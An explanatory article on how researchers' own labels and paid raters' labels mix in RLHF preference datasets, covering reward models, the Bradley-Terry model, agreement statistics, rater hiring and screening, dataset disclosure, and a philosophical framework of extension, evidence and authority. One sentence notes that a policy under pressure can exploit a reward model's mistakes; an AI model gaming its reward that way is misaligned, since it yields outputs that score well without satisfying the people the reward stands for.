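# Mixing researchers' own labels with paid raters' labels in preference datasets

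## Preference comparisons, reward models and the people who rate

Each entry in a preference dataset contains an input, two or more AI outputs for it, and a record of which output a person judged better. Each judgment is called a preference comparison. Developers use these datasets to train language models to give answers people like, mostly on tasks where no program can check whether an answer is right.

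Many of the judgments come from paid raters, who are hired by a developer or its supplier and have no part in designing the project. Others come from the researchers who design the dataset or the model that will train on it. Both kinds of label can end up in the same file. Whether mixing them does harm depends on how the two groups judge, what they judge, and whether anyone can still tell their labels apart.

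### One comparison, from prompt to policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made these datasets important. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to answer questions rather than merely continue the text. They then collect preference comparisons and use them to train a reward model, a second model that scores any output. Finally, they adjust the language model, now called the policy, so that its answers score higher.

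Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give an example of a preference comparison in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book. The example comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. The models were asked who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and advised the user to check recent sources. The rater preferred the GPT-4 answer.

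The new dataset entry contains the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer, but not the reason for the choice. The rater may have known that Zuma left office in 2018, or may have liked the fuller sentence or the caution at the end. Another rater might have found the same caution tiresome.

That entry becomes a training example for the reward model. Engineers usually build this model by taking an existing language model and replacing its final layer, which predicts the next word, with a small layer that produces a single number. The reward model scores the prompt with the Ramaphosa answer, then with the Zuma answer. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the first score relative to the second. After many thousands of these adjustments, the model can score answers that no person has read.

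The last step needs no rater. The policy answers a fresh prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model is only a stand-in for people, though, and a policy under enough pressure to raise the score can end up exploiting the model's mistakes. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper that set the standard recipe, therefore subtracted a penalty. In outline, their policy maximized

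r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives that answer, π₀(y|x) is the probability that the model gave it before this stage, and β sets how much drifting away costs. What one rater thought of a hedged answer about South Africa thus ends up weighing, very slightly, on how the policy answers everybody.

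Direct preference optimization, a variant of RLHF, skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons, so it still matters who made them. RLHF is now one of several stages of training. For mathematics and code, developers can often reward a model for passing an automatic check. AI models also supply some of the preference labels that people used to give, and Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown.

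### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from choices to scores, the reward model needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952: the log-odds of preferring one output to another equal the difference of their scores. As a probability,

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, A has a 73% chance of being preferred, because 1 / (1 + e^−1) is about 0.73. A gap of zero gives 50%, two points gives 88%, and three gives 95%.

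A reward model's prediction of which answer a rater will prefer depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores. Adding ten points to every score changes none of the predictions, so a reward of 4 means nothing on its own. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero point themselves, and they shifted the scores so that the example answers written by their contractors averaged zero.

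The training loss for one comparison, called the logistic loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the rater actually made:

loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected)

When two answers' scores differ by one, the loss is 0.31 if a rater picks the higher-scoring answer and 1.31 if the rater picks the lower-scoring one. Each label pushes the gap with a force equal to one minus the label's probability, which is 0.27 for the agreeing label and 0.73 for the contrary one. If 73 raters in 100 choose the higher-scoring answer, the pushes cancel (73 × 0.27 = 27 × 0.73) and the gap settles at one, so the size of the gap reflects how the labels split.

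The formula has no term for the person who gave the label. Liu and colleagues call human feedback "noisy, subjective, and heterogeneous", but the standard model gives each answer one score and treats every departure from that score as random.

When preference pairs come from rankings, counting a person's contribution in pairs overstates how much independent evidence it contains. Ouyang and colleagues asked each contractor to rank between four and nine answers per prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. They found that pairs from the same ranking were strongly correlated, and that shuffling them into the dataset as if they were independent made the reward model overfit, so they kept each ranking together in training.

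### Who does the rating

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that InstructGPT, the model they trained, would reflect the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)". People in such a group differ a good deal in what they know and in what they earn for the work.

Researchers know more than any other raters about what they are rating, typically including which models are being compared, what the project is for and which result would count as a success. Their salary doesn't depend on how many comparisons they complete. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes arrangements ranging from feedback by a paper's own authors, through small in-person studies, to large remote ones. A researcher label is a comparison or rating from someone in this position.

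Contractors know what the project's staff choose to explain, which can be a lot. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 people through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. It selected them with a screening test, trained them, gave them detailed written instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. On larger projects, contractors are further removed from the staff. Business Insider described a project for Meta, run by the data company Mercor, in which contractors ranked answers from different models. More than 5,000 people worked on it at its peak, according to two of them. Briefly's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers* recounts that when Mercor ended the project, it offered workers a new one at $16 an hour, $5 less than before. Mercor called the information inaccurate but did not specify what it disputed.

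Crowdworkers do small tasks on open online platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. They usually have no expertise in the subject and may know nothing about the project beyond the task page. They are typically paid by the task, so hourly figures are estimates. In a letter reported by the UCLA Anderson Review, legislators put median pay on Mechanical Turk at $1.77 an hour. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) blame the low quality of the first general-purpose preference datasets partly on the use of crowdworkers or volunteers with limited quality control.

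Their own dataset, built at the chip company NVIDIA, shows the shift since then toward hired experts. More than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions took part. They needed a relevant degree to rate science questions, experience as software engineers to rate code, and fluency to rate other languages. Such raters may know the subject better than the researchers do but know almost nothing about the project. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026) retells in Chinese a report by The Verge and New York Magazine about a content marketer who goes by Katya. She signed a contract with Mercor, agreed to a background check and installed monitoring software. Her first job was to write sample questions, ideal answers and lists of what made an answer ideal. Nobody told her whose AI she was training, and managers referred only to "the client".

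Expert pay varies widely. Recruiters have advertised $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). That is far above the median of $50 across 3,262 advertised rates in early December 2026, reported in the job board AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026). Advertised rates can also overstate what workers earn. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, workers on the platform Outlier said their hours in training and meetings were mostly unpaid, and one language worker in Portugal put the real rate at around $4.

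These categories overlap. A lawyer who rates legal answers through Mercor is also a contractor, and the term "hired expert" only means that the developer is paying for her expertise. The way people are paid probably affects their labels too. A rater paid by the task loses money by stopping to check a fact, such as who leads South Africa, while a salaried researcher can spend half an hour on one pair without losing pay.

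### Agreement, chance and kappa

The simplest way to compare two raters, or two groups of raters, is the agreement rate, which is how often two people pick the same output for the same comparison. The rate means little without the chance level. If one person picks at random, the two will still agree 50% of the time when there are two options and 25% of the time when there are four. Kaufmann and colleagues give the 25% figure alongside the agreement rates from an early RLHF project whose raters chose among four options. Because the chance levels differ, a raw agreement rate from four-way choices can't be compared directly with one from pairs.

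Blind picking isn't the only source of accidental agreement. Suppose two raters pay no attention to content, but each picks whichever answer appears first 80% of the time. They will agree on 68% of pairs (0.8² + 0.2²) without sharing any opinion about quality. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement p, subtracts the agreement c that the raters' own habits would produce by accident, and divides by the most that anyone could have gained over accident:

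κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so the two careless raters get 0 despite agreeing 68% of the time. It also makes agreement comparable across formats with different numbers of options. If raters use all the options equally often, 70% agreement on pairs and 55% agreement on four-way choices both give a kappa of 0.40.

When raters also record how strongly they prefer an answer, a weighted kappa counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Wang and colleagues used a scale from −3 to 3 and a weighting where a disagreement twice as large counts four times as much. They report a value of 0.89, but they calculated it after keeping only the three most similar labels for each item and discarding items where even those three were far apart, so it doesn't measure how much the raters agreed before this cleaning.

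Two raters with the same tastes can still have a low agreement rate. If both follow the Bradley-Terry model with the same scores, and the two answers' scores again differ by one, each rater independently picks the better answer 73% of the time, so they agree on only about 61% of such pairs (0.73² + 0.27²). To show that researchers and paid raters have different tastes, one must find less agreement between the two groups than within each group.

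### When the mixture matters

Mixing researchers' labels with paid raters' labels would be harmless if the two groups judged alike apart from random errors, but it matters when their preferences differ. For example, if researchers prefer terse answers and paid raters prefer full ones, the score gap between a terse answer and a full one depends on how many labels each group supplied, and it would change if the project hired more raters.

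Mixing the two groups' labels also matters when the groups label different items. If researchers label the safety questions and crowdworkers label the recipes, the reward model can learn the researchers' preferences on safety and the crowdworkers' preferences on recipes. Nobody can check this afterwards, because differences between the raters can't be distinguished from differences between the questions.

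Wang and colleagues found that two groups of paid raters differed in how firmly they judged responses. Scale AI's raters, who handled general, science and code questions, mostly gave firm verdicts. Raters from a second company, Translated, handled the other languages and hedged more. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters to give firm verdicts, or that the multilingual prompts were easier because they came from an older collection. The code prompts came from the same collection and still drew firm verdicts, which is slight evidence against the second explanation. But the two companies labeled separate sets of items, so the data can't show which explanation is right.

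If a dataset shows who gave each label, a developer can manage even a large difference between groups by comparing them, reweighting them or dropping one. Otherwise, the disagreement stays in the scores and looks like noise. People outside the companies usually can't check whether such a record exists. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

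## How researchers' judgments get into a preference dataset

Researchers can compare outputs themselves and add their own labels to a dataset. They can also influence paid raters' labels by deciding whom to hire, telling raters what to look for and correcting them. A record of who gave each label would show which labels came from researchers but not how they influenced the others, since a label that a rater gives after a researcher's correction is still recorded as the rater's.

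The best-documented cases come from early projects at OpenAI and DeepMind, between 2017 and 2022, and are not evidence of how either company works now.

### Researchers who label

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari game players from comparisons of video clips one to two seconds long. The rater could pick either clip, call a tie or answer "can't tell". On the eight robotics tasks, 700 comparisons per task were enough to come close to the results of ordinary training on the task's true reward.

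Contractors who knew neither the simulated environments nor the algorithm labeled six of those tasks. An author labeled the other two, Reacher (a robot arm that must stay near a target) and Cheetah (a running robot), "due to time constraints". Christiano and colleagues disclosed this in the caption of a results graph.

Each task had its own reward model, so no model was trained on both the author's labels and the contractors' labels, but the results mix the two. The graph shows eight robots learning from human feedback, and for two of them the feedback came from the author, who knew how the algorithm worked and presumably hoped it would succeed. Each task had only one run with human feedback, so we can't tell whether the author taught Cheetah better than a contractor would have.

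Christiano and colleagues supplied all the feedback themselves for three behaviors that had no ready-made reward function. They made 900 comparisons to teach a robot to do backflips, 800 to teach another to run on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach an agent playing the racing game Enduro to stay level with other cars. The two robot behaviors took less than an hour each. The contractors' instructions also contain an entry for the Enduro task, so contractors may have tried it, but Christiano and colleagues report that the feedback behind the published result was their own. The people who decided what a good backflip looked like therefore also gave every label. That seems fine for demonstrating that a person can teach a behavior that is hard to write down as a formula, but it would be less suitable if the behavior were meant to satisfy other people.

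*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) reports no labeling by its authors. Most of the labels came from a program that compared clips by the true game score. For the runs with human raters, the researchers used contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning and told them to judge only what they could see in the clips.

The researchers did, however, generate some labels from their own assumption that an expert plays better than an early imitator. In some experiments they took clips of the player from when it had only learned to imitate an expert game tester, paired them with clips of the tester's own play, and automatically recorded the tester's clip as the better one, without anyone looking at the pairs. On the fullest schedule this added 1,000 labels to the 500 that the annotator gave at the start. The assumption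 is usually safe, and the extra labels helped in three games where a player has to explore a lot before scoring. But they hurt in Breakout, where the tester had never used the strong trick of tunneling the ball behind the wall of blocks.

### Worked examples for a labeling firm

A researcher who labels only a few comparisons can still affect thousands of others if people learn the task from those examples. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained language models to continue stories in a given style and to summarize texts. Raters hired through Scale AI picked the best of four outputs. To explain the task, the researchers gave Scale short written instructions and about 100 comparisons they had labeled themselves, or around 50 for the style tasks.

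Ziegler and colleagues point out that the written instructions don't completely define the task, because raters also learned from these examples. In one style task, for instance, raters had to choose the most vividly descriptive continuation, considering both the number of physical details and how vivid they were. Raters can't tell from the instructions whether six dull details beat two striking ones, but they can learn this from a worked example without anyone writing down a rule.

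Scale then taught the task to a small group of trusted raters and had them label a large number of items. Items on which several of them agreed became benchmark questions. Scale mixed these questions into its freelancers' regular work and dropped freelancers who did badly on them. It sometimes also checked quality against a small number of the authors' own labels.

The summarization models were trained on up to 60,000 labels collected this way. Ziegler and colleagues describe their own 100 labels as examples for Scale, not as training data. Even if those had been included, they would have made up only about one label in 600, so their share of the data would be a poor measure of their influence. That influence seems to have weakened by the time it reached the raters' labels, since the authors agreed with one another a good deal more often than they agreed with Scale's raters.

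### Answer keys for hiring, feedback and firing

A gold label is a label treated as the correct answer when raters are tested. Researchers who write the gold labels therefore help determine who is allowed to rate.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used their own judgments to train and select raters who compared summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers first compared many summaries themselves, hired a few raters, discussed disagreements with them, and then drafted instructions for a larger group. New raters went through paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some pairs, they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept raters who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.

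The checking continued during the main work. Between 10% and 20% of each rater's comparisons came from a shared pool, so the team could see where raters disagreed and show them those cases. The researchers also labeled comparisons occasionally, to compare each rater's labels with their own. They kept good raters for the life of the project and fired the lowest performers. Most comparisons received only one label, so other raters usually couldn't outvote a rater the researchers had kept.

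OpenAI's screening for InstructGPT covered a wider range of material. The researchers marked a set of prompts and answers for sensitive content, such as toxic, sexual or political text, and measured how often applicants agreed with their marks. They also compared applicants' rankings of model answers with their own. Applicants then wrote answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7, and said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech. The researchers used soft cut-offs of 75% agreement for the marking and the ranking and a grade of 6 for the written answers, and made the final choice subjectively from anonymized applications.

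A made-up example shows how a cut-off like this can change a dataset's preferences without adding a single researcher label. Suppose half the applicants prefer terse answers, half prefer full ones, and the researchers who wrote the answer key prefer terse ones. In 40% of the test pairs the answers differ only in length. There, applicants who like terse answers match the key 85% of the time and applicants who like full answers match it 15% of the time. In the remaining pairs everyone matches it 85% of the time. The terse camp scores 85% overall, and the full camp scores

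0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.57

With a cut-off of 75%, only the applicants who prefer terse answers are hired. All the applicants together would have split evenly between terse and full answers, but those hired pick the terse answer 85% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this raises the score gap between a terse and a full answer from zero to about 1.7.

The result depends heavily on what is in the test. If length had decided the answer in only 10% of the pairs, the full camp would have scored 78% and passed. A cut-off does help screen out people who click at random, since they score about 50%. But a score of 57% could come from a careless rater or from a careful one with different taste, and a recruiter can't tell which from the score alone.

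Researchers don't have to write the answer key for a rater qualification test themselves. For the image dataset behind *HPSv3* (2025), a model that scores pictures by human preference, 20 professional artists labeled 600 pairs of images, and applicants had to match the artists' labels on at least 16 of 20 randomly drawn pairs. Someone guessing at random would pass about 0.6% of the time, and someone who matches the key on 80% of pairs in the long run would pass about 63% of the time. The artists' own "convergence rate" was 80%. If that means a typical artist matches the key on 80% of pairs, a typical artist would fail the test more than a third of the time.

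The researchers selected raters according to artists' taste rather than their own, though they had chosen to ask artists. After the test, raters had no fixed standard to meet, and between 9 and 19 of them judged each pair. But the model trained only on pairs where the raters' confidence level exceeded 95%, which excluded most pairs on which people really differ.

### Choosing the reward model

Researchers' judgments can also determine which reward model a project uses, even when other people provide all the training labels. Stiennon and colleagues trained many candidates, using at least seven learning rates and between three and ten random seeds, because data order and the random starting weights of the final layer both affected the result. They then picked the candidate that did best on a validation set of comparisons held back from training.

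Raters recorded on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. For each rater, the team worked out how confident the rater had to be before a label could be expected to agree with the researchers 80% of the time on average. Only held-back labels above that threshold stayed in the validation set for choosing a model.

A confident rater who shares the researchers' taste has a low threshold, so most of her labels count. If she were just as confident but had different taste, her threshold would be higher and fewer of her labels would count, perhaps none. The winning reward model is therefore the one that best predicts the paid raters' labels that researchers would probably have given too.

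I would not expect this to change a model much, since all the candidates learned from the same data.

The team also tried filtering the training data. Dropping low-confidence labels made the reward model less accurate, and excluding raters with low agreement did not help, so the team kept those labels.

### Instructions, chat rooms and office hours

Researchers' instructions affect every label in a dataset, including those from raters who never see the researchers' own choices. Christiano and colleagues told contractors to pick the clip "in which better things happen", and listed what counted as better for each robot. For Ant, a four-legged robot, the first priority was standing upright, and speed was only a tie-breaker. Ant learned markedly better from the contractors' labels than from labels computed from the true reward. Christiano and colleagues attributed this to the instruction about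 standing upright, which was their own idea but entered the dataset entirely through contractors' labels.

Some of the researchers' rules settle questions that reasonable people could answer differently. In the double-pendulum task, raters had to prefer a clip where the pendulum stayed at a medium height throughout over one where it was high for a while and then low.

A programming error in the project by Ziegler and colleagues showed how thoroughly a reward model can learn such a rule. Raters were supposed to choose the happiest continuation of a story but to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful. A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward, so the policy was trained to produce the text raters disliked most. The same error also reversed the penalty for drifting from the original model, and this second reversal kept the text fluent.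 The policy learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent.

Researchers fill gaps in their written instructions by talking with raters. Stiennon and colleagues listed six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. They gave no formula for trading one off against another, which they told raters was "something you'll pick up through practice and feedback on our website". That feedback included the researchers' own choices. The instructions for scoring summaries on a seven-point scale also included several examples that the researchers had scored and explained.

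Raters could also ask about difficult comparisons in a shared chat room, attend office hours and sometimes discuss disagreements with a researcher by video. A rater who asks about a hard pair may then enter the researcher's answer under her own ID, and no field in the dataset would show that the judgment came from the researcher.

Instructions can also change partway through a project. OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness first when labeling InstructGPT's training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A rater who followed both sets of instructions faithfully could rank the same two answers in opposite orders. Interpreting a rater's labels therefore requires knowing which instructions the rater had, as well as who the rater was.

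Some projects deliberately leave more of the judgment to raters. For the Community Alignment dataset, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India gave preferences according to their own opinion rather than an external rubric. The researchers still influenced the subject matter by guiding raters, with wording from the PRISM dataset, to talk to the model about something related to their values.

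### Evaluation labels

Researchers often label a finished model's outputs to check whether training worked. Even if these labels aren't used for training, they can determine which version of the model researchers keep and what readers believe about it.

Ziegler and colleagues routinely labeled results themselves during their experiments, because they knew they would at least try to do the task honestly. They were "epistemically uneasy" about publishing the numbers and made one exception, a check of whether summaries from four models made only statements that the source supported. The check covered 240 summaries, four for each of 30 Reddit posts and 30 news articles. Their main model, which mostly copied sentences, was accurate on 26 of the posts and 29 of the articles. A model trained on human-written summaries was accurate on 8 and 19.

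Authors can judge accuracy fairly safely, since anyone with the article can check their judgments, but overall quality is harder to check. The unpublished labels may have mattered more than the published ones if the authors used them to decide which experiments to continue.

Stiennon and colleagues reviewed a sample of 143 of their raters' evaluation judgments because they were surprised that raters preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written summary that came with it. In 20 of the judgments, the rater had scored the opening sentences at least three points higher on the seven-point scale. The researchers read the raters' explanations and decided the reasons made sense, since 13 of those 20 human-written summaries left out a key point and 10 contained information that wasn't in the article.

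The researchers let those 20 labels stand. If they had thrown them out as mistakes, the human-written summaries would have gained about half a point relative to the opening sentences. The check was careful and honest, but a surprising result prompted it. If researchers look this closely only at surprises, errors in the direction they expected are more likely to remain.

Evaluation labels can become training labels. Throughout training, Ziegler and colleagues had Scale's raters compare the current policy with the original model to track progress, and then added those comparisons to the reward model's training data. So a statement that researchers labeled "only for evaluation" is informative only if the evaluation labels were kept out of training.

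### What dataset releases disclose

The summarization data that Stiennon and colleagues released contain 64,832 comparisons. According to the documentation, OpenAI's *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), each comparison includes the post, both summaries, the model or person that produced each summary, the rater's choice and confidence, a batch number and a coded "worker" ID. The ID makes it possible to group labels by rater, but no field records whether the worker was a contractor or a researcher.

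Researchers made comparisons during Stiennon and colleagues' project, and the labeling website could send labels to a central database of all the human data. Neither fact shows that the researchers' labels are in the released training files. The paper describes the reward model as learning from the judgments of the project's labelers, which suggests contractors. An outsider couldn't confirm this from the released fields.

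In Anthropic's 2022 preference data on helpfulness and harmlessness, each line holds two texts, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected", but no rater ID. The same repository also contains conversations in which people tried to provoke a model into harmful answers. Those records include an ID for each person and a flag for whether they came from Upwork or Mechanical Turk.

Missing information about raters affects later research. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) tested a training method designed for people whose preferences vary in strength. It used Anthropic's data as a "relatively preference homogeneous control case" because the data have no demographic or subgroup annotations. That is a reasonable description of what an analyst can observe, but the lack of annotations doesn't show that the raters agreed with one another or were all the same kind of rater.

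A preference dataset can record more about each label. *ResponseRank* (2025), a study of learning from the strength of preferences, uses a dataset called MultiPref, which has four labels for each of 10,461 comparisons. Two come from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers. MultiPref also records how strongly each rater preferred an answer and how long the rater took. Both groups are paid raters, so MultiPref can't be used to compare researchers with paid raters, but the same design would work with researchers as one of the groups.

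It is hard to find a recent preference dataset with a stated share of labels from the researchers who built it. Most of the documented recent cases, such as Community Alignment and NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference, describe hired raters. Researchers may now label less, or they may just report it less.

Some machine learning papers don't report who labeled their data. In *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2019), Geiger and colleagues examined machine learning papers that used Twitter data. Among papers with new human-labeled training data, about 75% gave some information about who the labelers were and 55% gave the number of labelers, according to the follow-up study *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (2021). None reported what crowdworkers earned. The sample came mostly from preprints in one field, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere.

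In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, a much larger audit of research on language, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 labeling tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. Reporting improved over that period. Papers frequently describe how labelers were recruited, their expertise and how much they labeled, but often omit how they were trained, how often they agreed and how disagreements were resolved. These gaps are worst in studies that evaluate models.

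Kunilovskaya and colleagues tested the extraction against an answer key they built from 41 papers. At least two people labeled each paper, and some of them had co-authored the audit. The language model agreed with the key about as well as the human labelers agreed with one another, though neither score was high (0.606 and 0.585 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The audit selected papers by searching for terms such as "human evaluation" in titles and abstracts, so papers that barely mention their labelers were less likely to be included.

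## What the labels are supposed to represent

A researcher who changes a paid rater's label may improve the dataset or damage it, depending on what the rater was asked to do. If the rater was asked to apply the researcher's idea of a good answer, the change fixes a mistake. If the rater was asked to report what ordinary users like, it replaces a user's opinion with the researcher's. Many projects don't specify which of these tasks their raters were given.

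The philosophy paper *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that raters can play: extension, evidence and authority.

### Extension, evidence and authority

Under extension, raters apply the designers' beliefs or preferences to cases the designers have no time to judge. A rater should answer as she thinks the designers would. If they think she got a case wrong, they have "no reason at all not to overrule" her.

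When labels are treated as evidence, a rater's judgment gives the designers a reason to change their minds. It can be evidence about a fact, such as whether an answer is true, or about what a community thinks, such as whether a joke would offend people. A rater needs relevant knowledge to be useful on facts. She can provide evidence of a community's views either by being good at guessing what its members think or by belonging to a representative sample of them.

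On the authority view, the raters' choice counts because of who they are, so the designers have a reason to act on it even if they think it is mistaken. Coyne doesn't think a lone rater has this authority. He thinks a group, which he compares to a "mini-legislature", can have it if its members are a random or representative selection of the population and the developer agrees to be bound by their choices.

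The roles call for different datasets. Coyne doesn't discuss whether researchers may label, so the last column gives what his definitions seem to imply.

| Role | Whom to hire | Checking raters | Combining votes | May researchers label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Researchers' gold labels, or agreement among raters | A majority is usually enough | Yes, they set the standard |
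| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Agreement among raters | A majority is usually enough | Yes, if they know the subject |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know its views | Neither gold labels nor agreement | Keep the split | Only as members of the sample |
| Authority | A random, representative panel | Neither gold labels nor agreement | Depends on what is fair | Only if the draw picks them |

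Majority votes suit factual questions because of Condorcet's jury theorem. If raters judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, a majority of five is right 68% of the time, and larger groups are right more often. When the labels are meant to represent a community's views, the developer wants to know how those views are split, and recording a 60–40 division as a win loses that information.

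If 1,000 researchers live in a country of 260 million adults, only about one in 260 randomly drawn panels of 1,000 adults would include a researcher. Researchers who add their own votes to a public panel therefore give themselves far more than their share.

Coyne's "no reason at all" seems too strong, even for extension. Designers who want only their own standard applied can still learn from a rater that they have misapplied it. Stiennon and colleagues, for instance, sided with their raters after reviewing the scores that had surprised them.

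### A blunt medical answer

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has been taking 1,000 mg of paracetamol every three hours, day and night, for back pain, and asks whether that is all right. That is 8 grams a day, twice the usual adult maximum. One answer tells him to stop now and call a doctor today because the dose can destroy his liver. The other sympathizes, explains that he is over the recommended limit, and suggests that he speak to a pharmacist. A researcher prefers the blunt answer. Of five crowdworkers, one agrees with her and four prefer the gentle answer.

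Under extension, the researcher's choice is the label and four crowdworkers made a mistake. The team would explain the choice to them and, if the same mistake recurred, rewrite the instructions.

If the labels are evidence about a fact, the team first has to specify that fact, such as which answer is more likely to make the man stop in time. If each crowdworker is right about such questions 60% of the time, the gentle answer's lead of three votes multiplies the odds in its favor by (0.6/0.4)³, or about 3.4. The researcher's vote should outweigh that lead only if she is right more than 77% of the time. A pharmacist might be right that often, but training in machine learning is no reason to expect it. This calculation holds only if the crowdworkers judge independently. If all four voted that way only because they dislike rudeness, their votes are little more evidence than a single vote.

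If the labels are evidence about what users prefer, the team should record that four of the five raters (80%) chose the gentle answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this puts the gentle answer 1.39 points ahead. Adding the researcher's vote makes it four out of six and halves the gap to 0.69. Five raters are too few to establish what users prefer. If users were evenly divided, there would still be a 19% chance that at least four of five raters would pick the gentle answer.

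Under the authority view, these five crowdworkers' votes aren't binding, because they weren't chosen to represent the public. If they had been a properly selected panel and the developer had agreed to follow its decision, the gentle answer would win and the researcher couldn't overrule it. Coyne allows that a panel's discretion may have limits, and a developer could presumably refuse to train on a vote for telling the man to carry on.

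Coyne would split the comparison into separate questions, treating the accuracy of a medication dose as a matter of fact and tone as mainly for the developer to decide. This only partly works here because, although raters can judge the dose separately, bluntness may affect whether the man stops, which is also a matter of fact and one that nobody can determine from the text. Someone must then decide how much weight to give accuracy relative to tone. Coyne acknowledges this and replies that the weighting is itself a question for extension, evidence or authority, but the developer must still choose among them.

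### Combining the roles

Coyne calls a mixture of extension and authority "flatly inconsistent". Raters have authority only if they represent the public independently of what the designers want. They lose that independence if the designers hire them for agreeing with the designers, train them on the designers' worked examples, or overrule them when they deviate.

This argument is convincing for contested questions, but it doesn't rule out every test. Someone who clicks at random represents nobody, and designers can detect him with gold labels on items with obvious answers, without favoring any opinion. Coyne also accepts that the designers choose which values the panel considers and how to count its votes. They can set the question as long as the panel answers it, though setting the question already gives them a lot of influence.

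Extension and evidence usually conflict too, because a label can't follow both the designers' taste and an independent standard when the two differ. Coyne makes an exception for designers who prefer to follow something other than their own taste. If they want the model to treat as harmful whatever the public considers harmful, a rater who extends the designers' judgment has to consider the public's views. The team should then hire people who know or represent those views, even if those people disagree with the designers.

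When a team wants its labels to reflect public opinion, a researcher's gold label is a guess about that opinion, and a survey can show it to be wrong. A team that says it wants to follow the public but never checks its gold labels with outsiders is, in practice, still extending its own judgment.

Evidence and authority combine more easily. Coyne borrows the example of a jury. People have reason to accept its verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because jurors are randomly selected.

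For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of several prompts. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a reasoning model applying the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. People agreed with the reasoning model about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and critiques of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

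OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, deferred others and set some aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence but had no authority, because OpenAI had not agreed to be bound by their decisions. OpenAI said this openly and listed legitimacy among its remaining concerns. But Coyne thinks the public's decision should be binding on politically controversial questions, which were one of the areas where the participants and the Model Spec differed.

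In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) brought the public in earlier, by asking it for the principles used to train a model. An AI then applied those principles to particular answers. Coyne points out that the AI was extending the judgment of the people consulted, so the judgment being extended doesn't have to be the developer's.

### What three projects said they were doing

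Stiennon and colleagues came close to describing raters' labels as an extension of their own. They wanted summaries "as good as possible, according to our judgments" and hired raters because they had "limited capacity to do comparisons". Screening raters against the researchers' gold labels suited that purpose. They were also reacting to an earlier OpenAI project in which raters had approved summaries the researchers considered fairly poor.

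"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" uses researcher labels as the gold standard for summaries because it considers it fairly straightforward to decide what makes a good one. It says researcher labels are probably not an appropriate gold standard for tasks where people might disagree about how a model should behave. For those tasks, it recommends that people from the affected groups help define good behavior and be hired to label it.

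Coyne also classes InstructGPT as extension, quoting its researchers' statement that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". The hiring test supports him, but the quotation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it describes whose preferences influenced the model without saying whose should. The InstructGPT team listed their own preferences as the second influence, after the raters' and before those of OpenAI's customers, and added that they weren't claiming any of these groups was the right source.

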